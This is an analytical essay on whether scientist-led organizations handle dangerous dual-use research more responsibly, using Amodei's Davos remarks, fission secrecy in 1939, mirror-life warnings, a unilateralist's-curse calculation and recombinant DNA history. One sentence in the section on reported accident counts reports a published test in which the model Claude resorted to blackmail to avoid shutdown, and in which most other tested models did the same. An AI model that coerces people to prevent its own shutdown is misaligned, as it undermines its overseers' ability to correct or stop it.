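# Are scientist-led research organizations more cautious with dangerous dual-use work?

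## The claim and what would test it

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results or materials could also cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine or make a more dangerous virus. AI developers describe their field similarly. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called AI a "dual purpose technology" on a panel that the World Economic Forum transcribed. Someone has to decide which work goes ahead, what precautions to take, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Some people in the AI industry think scientists make these decisions more responsibly than businesspeople do.

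Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for that view in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. A Wall Street Journal interviewer asked him to expand on a remark from the day before, and Chiang posted a transcript of the answer in *Read With Me*. Amodei said that AI came out of decades of mostly academic research, combined with the infrastructure and cash of the large internet companies. People with a scientific background therefore run some of the leading AI companies (he named himself and Hassabis), and entrepreneurs of the social-media generation run others. He said that scientists have a long tradition of thinking about the effects of what they build and of "not ducking responsibility" for it. In his account, they want to create something for the world, so they worry about the cases where it could go wrong. He said that different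 "selection effects" operated on the social-media entrepreneurs, and suggested that one might call the way they dealt with consumers manipulation. He concluded that all this leads to "different attitudes".

Amodei's claim was about attitudes, which is weaker than a claim about conduct. He did not say that companies run by scientists have fewer accidents or stop dangerous projects more often. On the panel with Hassabis, which Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January, he made a related claim about success. He said that researchers lead both Anthropic and the research side of Google, and that companies of that kind are the ones that will do well. The commentator Romero (2026), in *How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race*, described a contest between scientists and businessmen that the scientists were winning. None of these claims comes with a comparison of safety records.

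Two months before Davos, Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He has since gone further. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. By June he was arguing that government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In late November he said that AI must answer to democracy, Constantin (2026)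 reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

These positions are compatible, since a person can believe that scientists are better stewards than social-media founders and also that neither group should do the job unsupervised. But the belief about scientists has a weak version and a strong one, which are easy to confuse. The weak version is that scientist-led organizations are somewhat more careful than others, and the strong version is that they are careful enough for the rest of society to leave safety to them. Amodei asserts something close to the weak version and rejects the strong one. Only the strong version would justify lighter outside control of a company because a scientist runs it.

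### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for trusting scientist-led organizations needs about six claims:

1. Scientists see the dangers of their own work early.
2. They act on what they see.
3. Career, funding and commercial incentives do not override this.
4. The restraint that leaders or colleagues agree on reaches daily practice.
5. Organizations with other kinds of leaders do worse.
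6. What holds in biology and nuclear physics carries over to AI companies.

Scientists may plausibly spot danger early, because the person running an experiment usually knows more about it than anyone else, but experts can still disagree about the danger. Rogelberg recounts that when Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had thwarted a largely AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the people raising the alarm of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, are both scientists, and at least one of them misjudged the matter despite his training.

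Some of the best evidence for a sceptic comes from Amodei's own remarks about incentives. In the same Davos interview, he said that it is very hard to fight your own business incentives, and easier to choose a business model that gives you less need to fight them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it does not have to maximize the engagement of a billion free users. That may well be a sound choice, but it would mean that good conduct comes from the source of revenue, and a chief executive with a business degree could make the same choice. In February 2026 he spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work made harder to bear. The same month Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the company and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. According to a reporter interviewed on the public television station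 TPT, Jacob Coxon, another researcher who left Anthropic, concluded that competition keeps any company from doing this work safely.

Testing the claim requires comparing scientists with other leaders. Even if scientists notice dangers, hold back and train their staff well, the claim about their special responsibility fails if engineers, naval officers and plant managers do the same things as often. A celebrated moratorium by researchers is therefore not enough to support the claim by itself. Nor does a shocking accident in a university laboratory refute the weak version of the claim unless organizations with other leaders do better with similar hazards.

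### What counts as scientist-led

"Scientist-led" covers at least three arrangements, and a good record in one of them is poor evidence about another.

Amodei had in mind a scientist as chief executive, who can order a halt inside the company, subject to its board and investors, but has no power over competitors. On the Davos panel, he said he wished the world had five to ten years to prepare for AI that outperforms humans at everything, but he expected it to have one or two. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, who could surely work it out. By September he was saying "We need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO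 Dario Amodei*. The constraint may be real, but a leader who simply did not want to lose ground would give the same answer, so a listener cannot tell from the answer which is true.

In a collective decision by peers, the researchers in a field agree on limits for everyone in it, as molecular biologists did at the Asilomar meeting of 1975. Such an agreement can solve the problem Amodei described, because the rivals stop together. But no chief executive can enforce it, so it depends on journals, funders and reputation to make people comply. The participants must also be few enough, and have similar enough interests, to reach an agreement.

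Most academic science uses a third arrangement, in which a principal investigator controls the laboratory. This scientist heads a research group, raises its money, chooses its projects and directs its daily work. Principal investigators are closer to the laboratory work than any other kind of leader discussed here. They probably hired the person handling the dangerous material, whom a company chief may never meet. But their next grant depends on the results, and the students who might object to a shortcut need references from them.

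Principal investigators in biology are subject to some checks on biosafety, which means preventing accidental infection or release, and biosecurity, which means guarding against theft and misuse. Laboratories grade their containment on four biosafety levels. Level 1 is an ordinary bench for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds precautions for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and relies on controlled airflow and restricted entry. At level 4, staff handle the most lethal agents in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The level describes a room, its equipment and its procedures, but does not measure how faithfully people follow those procedures.

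A research institution appoints an institutional biosafety committee to review its work with genetically modified or hazardous organisms. The principal investigator submits a plan, and the committee checks the proposed containment and may ask for changes. Many members are colleagues of the people they review, and the institution benefits from the researchers' grants. The committee is therefore mainly a form of self-regulation, in which people make and enforce the rules for their own work. Independent oversight requires a body that neither does nor funds the work and does not answer to those who do, so even a diligent committee may not qualify.

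### What counts as caution

People use "responsible" for at least three kinds of behaviour, which should be measured separately. An organization can show restraint by forgoing or pausing risky work, operate safely by having few accidents and releases in the work it chooses to do, and be candid by promptly reporting failures to the people who need to know.

Suppose a virology institute called Marlow is led by a distinguished virologist, who turns down two well-funded projects in one year because the results might help someone build a weapon. That year the staff also have twelve accidents, mostly spills and torn gloves, because the director never turned those concerns into training or working equipment. Marlow reports only three of the accidents to its regulator, some months late. Its restraint in choosing projects is admirable, but its reporting is bad, so whether it looks cautious depends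 on whether someone hears about the refused projects or sees the accident records.

The example is artificial, but the pattern is common because different people produce the three kinds of behaviour. Restraint can come from a single decision by the leader. Safe operation depends on technicians, maintenance budgets and routine work repeated thousands of times. Candour depends on how the organization treated the last person who reported a mistake. A leader with a conscience will not necessarily get all three right, and the tradition Amodei described, of scientists thinking about the effects of their technology, bears most directly on restraint.

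### Why the evidence is hard to read

Nobody assigns leaders to organizations at random. Scientists tend to run organizations that do exploratory work, while managers tend to run those that do routine work, which is easier to make safe. The leaders are also a selected group, a point Amodei made about social-media entrepreneurs that applies to scientists in his position as well. By February 2026 Anthropic put its value at $380 billion. A scientist who builds a company of that size has been selected by investors, customers and competition in much the same way as any other founder, and may resemble those founders more than the professors whose tradition he invokes. Anthropic also chose business customers, so if it does behave better than a consumer-facing rival, either its leader's training or its source of income could explain the difference.

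Reported accident counts mislead because they omit unreported accidents and don't adjust for hours worked, and these two errors can favour different institutes. Suppose Marlow has a neighbour, Denholm, run by a former hospital manager. Denholm has six accidents in the year and reports all six within a day. The public record shows three accidents at Marlow and six at Denholm, so the scientist's institute looks twice as safe. The true counts are twelve and six, which makes Denholm look safer. But if Marlow's staff spent 40,000 hours handling dangerous organisms and Denholm's spent 10,000, Marlow had three accidents per 10,000 hours and Denholm had six, so Marlow looks safer again. The reported counts alone are not enough to tell which institute is safer.

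Careful organizations often look worse on paper for this reason. According to CBS News, Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and the company said almost all the popular models it tested from other developers did too. A reader who counted only what each company had disclosed about its own models could easily rank the company that searched hardest for problems as the most dangerous. Disclosure is also ambiguous, since critics call Anthropic's warnings "safety theater" that builds the brand. It is better evidence of candour when it hurts the organization that makes it.

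Hazards also differ in whom they endanger. An escaped virus can spread far beyond the building, whereas a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation, mostly harms the people standing nearby. Those people have a personal reason to be careful, apart from any sense of social responsibility. AI developers share the risk from a dangerous model with everyone else but are in no special physical danger while they build it, so people with a good safety record handling plutonium may be less careful with software.

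Some kinds of evidence avoid part of this problem. When a laboratory changes managers but continues much the same work, as Los Alamos did when it passed from university to corporate management, the leadership changes while the hazard stays roughly constant. Records of accidents found by outside inspectors depend less on an organization's candour than records of accidents it reports itself. Evidence of restraint is useful when scientists gave something up by holding back, such as a publication, a grant or a lead over a rival who carried on, because even an indifferent leader would probably agree to pause with nothing to lose.

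## Whether scientists see dangers early and hold back

In 1939, nuclear physicists had just learned of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and whoever published the next result would get the credit for it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard nevertheless asked his colleagues not to publish such results, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

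According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard had been looking since 1933 for a chain reaction, in which one particle strikes an atom and releases two, which strike two more atoms, and so on. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. He predicted that many people would call this premature until it was too late. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

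In January 1939 Szilard took his concern to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He had seen the possibility of a bomb himself, but he doubted that a splitting uranium atom would release enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

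By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said "after all this is a democracy," gave way to the majority, and asked the journal to hold the papers.

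The campaign spread quickly. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that physicists could keep the secret, but he went along. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them.

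Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. Weart reconstructs their reasons from letters and later interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in the open fellowship of scientists. His team could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, was promoted by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the team might struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they expected long before any weapon. They also thought the papers would reach Germany whatever they did, and a mistaken American news release had led them to think the main facts were already out. In early April they cabled that they would publish. Columbia released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their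 governments, which began to support research on uranium.

Joliot-Curie, Fermi and Bohr were not careless. They were right that nobody could make a practical bomb from tons of natural uranium, the only kind of bomb anyone then had in mind. They had not considered that someone might separate a large amount of the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium. But the French team's reasons also included worries about priority and funding, which had nothing to do with the size of the danger. According to the third premise, such worries will not override a scientist's judgement, and here they at least helped to do so.

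Scientists began to withhold their work in a more organized way a year later. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard held back a paper of his own and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He had already told the government's uranium committee that young physicists should be compensated for this sacrifice, and suggested extra pay. The committee did little, and in April 1940 an admiral sitting in on one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

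At about that time Fermi and Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the number secret, but he kept it secret when George Pegram, the physicist who handled the group's administration, asked him to. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

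Some of the people closest to the work still missed its significance. Louis Turner at Princeton wrote a paper that pointed to the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a step on the same route because they had not connected their research with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just started asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would show sensitive ones only to a few researchers. He promised to publish them eventually with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

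This record supports the second premise. The physicists gave up important publications, and their silence probably did some good. But they had an unusually strong motive, because France was falling to the German army while Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists also restricted only publication and carried on with the research. Szilard himself had worked with Albert Einstein to get the government to support it.

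### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The wartime bomb project raised a danger that secrecy could not reduce. Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat and make more nitrogen fuse, and the fire might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he "didn't believe it from the first minute," and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

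A fusion reaction in the air dies out if the hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it. Bethe estimated that the first bomb would produce too little heat and pressure to start such a reaction. But according to an account in Physics Today, Compton later recalled that the physicists had wanted further experiments to confirm this. Nobody had measured the relevant reaction probabilities when the project tested the bomb in July 1945, so the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition.

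Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the full analysis the following year, after the test and the bombing of two cities. They found no danger even when they assumed very high temperatures. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report remained classified until 1973.

The figure of three chances in a million that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere came from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and a letter-writer named Dudley repeated it more than a decade later. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The number is therefore poor evidence of what the physicists believed in 1945. Bethe was probably right about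 the physics, but his later certainty went further than the data available before the test.

Oppenheimer, Compton, Bethe and their colleagues, all of whom were working to build the bomb, judged the remaining doubt acceptable. Everyone else on Earth shared the risk and could not know about it. The episode supports the first premise well, since an administrator without physics would probably never have thought to ask the question. It is weak evidence of restraint, because the physicists reached an answer that let them continue, and nobody learned what they would have done if Bethe's estimates had shown a smaller margin of safety.

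### The warning against mirror life

More recently, biologists have asked colleagues to give up a whole line of research, the creation of mirror bacteria, as some of their predecessors did for a time with other work in 1974. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and by most estimates nobody will be able to for at least a decade.

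In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that work aimed at creating mirror bacteria be neither funded nor permitted unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Most of the 38 had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Two of them, Adamala and Glass, explained their change of mind in a separate essay, *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, and wrote that they had begun work on a mirror cell in about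 2018.

Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger of mirror-image life in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. Yet in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose ideas to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, and chose mirror bacteria as one of the best. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Glass also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Funders in China and Germany also backed research on mirror biology.

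The serious review began elsewhere, when someone at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization concerned with catastrophic risks, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organization began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity. Esvelt grew alarmed and in 2022 took the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none could reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Kate Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant to explore mirror-life technologies, said she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first.

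All of these people except possibly the person at the funder were scientists, so the first premise holds in some form. But the scientists who saw the danger were outside the group building the technology, which had spent years looking at its promise. Similarly, Szilard had no job or laboratory of his own in early 1939, while Joliot-Curie had a team and a research programme to protect. A scientist who runs an AI company is closer to Joliot-Curie's position. People also remember these episodes because somebody raised an alarm, so the episodes cannot show how often nobody does.

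The warning has had considerable effect. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers supported caution. An article in Think Global Health reported no known remaining research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reported that, as of July, no group was known to be trying to create it.

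Most of this restraint is voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments to prepare for stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND are less patient with gradual measures. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the concerns or think they can control the risk.

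### What the restraint cost

Most of the scientists who signed the warning lost fairly little by giving up mirror bacteria. Making the bacteria was at least a decade off, and Adamala and Glass say that very few laboratories were interested in it. The signatories recommended no new restrictions on making mirror-image molecules for drugs, and they wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. A scientist who abandons a distant project loses an ambition and perhaps a grant, while one who abandons current work may also have to dismiss staff, leave students with unfinished dissertations and let a rival publish the result.

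The disagreement is sharpest over current laboratory work. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that make proteins. Adamala and others want work to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because they think the path from there to a mirror organism would be fairly short. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and says he is still years away. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) opposed halting such work, arguing that mirror ribosomes could greatly speed up drug discovery and that no laboratory can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He would write stricter rules once a laboratory can do that, since a mirror cell would be much harder to make.

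Zhu has an obvious interest in the answer, but he could still be right. He has joined more than a dozen investigators in a voluntary commitment not to create dangerous molecules or organisms. Some sceptics have less at stake. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Yet at a workshop in September 2025 he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The workshop's participants disagreed widely about the threat and lacked much of the evidence needed to assess it.

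The main question is whether the world would get a warning. Zhu's checkpoint works only if the remaining steps are slow and visible. Kalra and colleagues think there are few reliable early signs, and that by the first successful experiment it might already be too late to contain the danger. If they are right, scientists have to give up useful work before they have proof that it is dangerous, which is a much harder test of restraint than most of the signatories have faced.

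### When one laboratory can act for all

A single laboratory could create mirror life even if all the others held back, just as one group's refusal to cooperate made the 1939 pact fail. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own honest estimate of the step's value, the most optimistic group decides, so the step may happen even if most of the groups think it is a mistake.

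Suppose a project has a true value of -1, on a scale where anything below zero does more harm than good. Five laboratories each estimate that value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, so it wrongly goes ahead when its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five refrain is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. If they voted instead and all obeyed the result, the project would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. Fermi accepted a vote of this kind in New York, but Joliot-Curie was not bound by it.

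The calculation assumes the laboratories' errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who went to the same graduate schools and read the same journals. The table shows what happens as the errors become more alike. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means all five laboratories make exactly the same error.

| Correlation between errors | A given laboratory goes ahead | At least one of five goes ahead | A majority of five favours it |
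|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because a bad project has fewer separate chances to go ahead when five laboratories think alike. But they also make a vote less useful. The 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria was near the bottom of the table because almost everyone there had the same blind spot, so a vote would have approved the project. It took immunologists and ecologists, who had different knowledge and presumably made different mistakes, to change the result.

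Voting does not help much against a shared incentive either. If every laboratory also expects a private gain worth 1 from going ahead, such as a grant or a lead over its rivals, then each favours the harmful project half the time. If their errors are independent, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time, and a majority vote approves the project half the time. Giving each laboratory a veto would prevent more bad projects but also block more good ones. For a project with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would wrongly object 58% of the time, which is roughly the outcome Zhu fears for his field.

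Better judgement helps most when all the laboratories have it. If scientific training halved the size of the errors, a laboratory with no private incentive would go ahead with the harmful project only about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five such laboratories would do so would fall from 58% to 11%. If only one of the five had better judgement and the other four were ordinary, the chance would fall only to 51%. If the errors of five ordinary laboratories were independent, obeying a majority vote would reduce the risk more than giving all five better judgement.

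## Recombinant DNA: the pause, the rules and the breaches

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from unrelated organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could make people ill. The biologists paused some of their experiments but kept publishing, the opposite of what American physicists studying fission had done in 1940. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. The pause is probably the best evidence that scientists will hold back from work they think is dangerous. The following years support that claim less well, because by then there were written rules to break and money to be made.

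### The experiment Berg gave up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In December 1970 a new graduate student, Janet Mertz, began work on a plan to copy the virus's genes in the bacterium *E. coli* so the laboratory could study how they cause cancer. Biologists widely used *E. coli*, but other strains live in the human gut.

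Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might carry a cancer gene into people, and on 28 June 1971 he telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, he then asked other scientists, some of whom thought there was a line nobody should cross until they knew more. He postponed the experiment that autumn and never resumed it.

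*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that the decision lost Mertz a chance to be the first person to clone a gene. In 1972 she helped discover a much easier way of joining DNA and used it to make the molecule she had originally meant to copy. When somebody at a meeting that August asked whether she had put the molecule into bacteria, she answered that she had sterilized it instead. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned genes the next year, using DNA that did not come from a tumour virus, and became the legal inventors of the technique. Berg was upset to find that John Morrow, another of his students, had worked with them.

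Berg and his student gave up a famous result while others nearby carried on, which is strong evidence of restraint. But the warning came from outside the laboratory. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who explained that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. Even Berg's laboratory, which set the example for restraint, had not been keeping its virus away from its staff. When Berg had their blood tested in about 1973, everyone had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure to the virus, though nobody fell ill.

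Not every scientist who ran an institution behaved like Berg. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients accepted precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and then director of Cold Spring Harbor, approached him and listed ways to force him to hand over the viruses. Lewis sent samples the next month, but he pressed NIH to make recipients sign an undertaking, and it eventually did.

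### The 1974 letter

In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. He told them that if they did not at least define the hazards, they would be playing Russian roulette with their own health and other people's. In response to such worries, Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Both men understood the biology but disagreed about how much risk other people should bear, a question that scientific training does not settle.

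That June, Boyer described his and Cohen's cloning method at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting. Two young researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. In about half an hour the next morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the problem. They also agreed to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* in September. The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee.

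Berg and six colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg recalled Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In a letter published in July, which Cohen and Boyer also signed, the group asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of work. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group also told researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

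The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan also knew of no violation. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he was already running and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum urging even tighter limits. Most laboratories gave up less than he did. The pause lasted about seven months, it covered only part of the field, and everyone knew that scientists would soon meet to reconsider it.

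### Asilomar and what it left out

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose the guests. The organizers also admitted 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked members of the same group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on physical containment and careful staff.

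On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say in it. One lawyer described how an injured worker might sue. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organizers worked through the night on a statement. In the morning Berg called for a show of hands, and the participants agreed that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final statement. Cohen protested that he had not seen the exact wording.

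David Baltimore, one of the organizers, had opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

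Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the cloning technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Berg did know, and Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's view that he feared publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first cloning experiments, asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen had said that he would not gain personally, and the university later argued that it could use licences to make companies follow safety rules. Even so, the participants had an obvious interest in knowing about the application, because they were deciding how fast the technique should spread.

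### How the rules matched containment to risk

Within a day of the meeting's end, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. NIH, which paid for most of this research in the United States, published full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level on each of two scales.

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, much like today's biosafety levels. Biological containment had three, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which was unlikely to settle in the human gut. EK2 required a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, animal tests also had to confirm that the weakened strain was safe.

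If the two barriers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose an experiment uses 10 billion bacteria and one in 10,000 gets out of the room, so that a million escape. If they belong to an EK2 strain, an average of one bacterium would survive for every hundred such experiments. The calculation doesn't hold if the same cause can defeat both barriers, as when a tired researcher picks up the wrong strain and also forgets to close a door.

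The rules were strictest for DNA that the scientists thought was most likely to carry something harmful to people. At Asilomar they were especially wary of mammalian DNA, because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect humans. They were also wary of "shotgun" experiments, which used random pieces of an organism's entire DNA, because nobody knew what the pieces contained. They prohibited some experiments on antibiotic resistance. These judgments of risk were guesses, and as Fredrickson points out, the rules often restricted the experiments that could have replaced the guesses with data.

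The guidelines made the principal investigator responsible for supervising safety and reporting problems in writing to NIH and the institution's biosafety committee. Researchers could use a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium, only in the kinds of experiments for which NIH had certified it.

### The race for the insulin gene

By the time the guidelines appeared, companies also wanted to use the technique. Boyer had founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976. Insulin was an obvious product, and academic teams were racing to clone the rat insulin gene as a step towards the human one. The Institute of Medicine's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) names UCSF, Harvard and the City of Hope medical centre as the main groups working on insulin. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, recalled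 in an oral history that he was sometimes too tense to sleep and went to the laboratory in the middle of the night.

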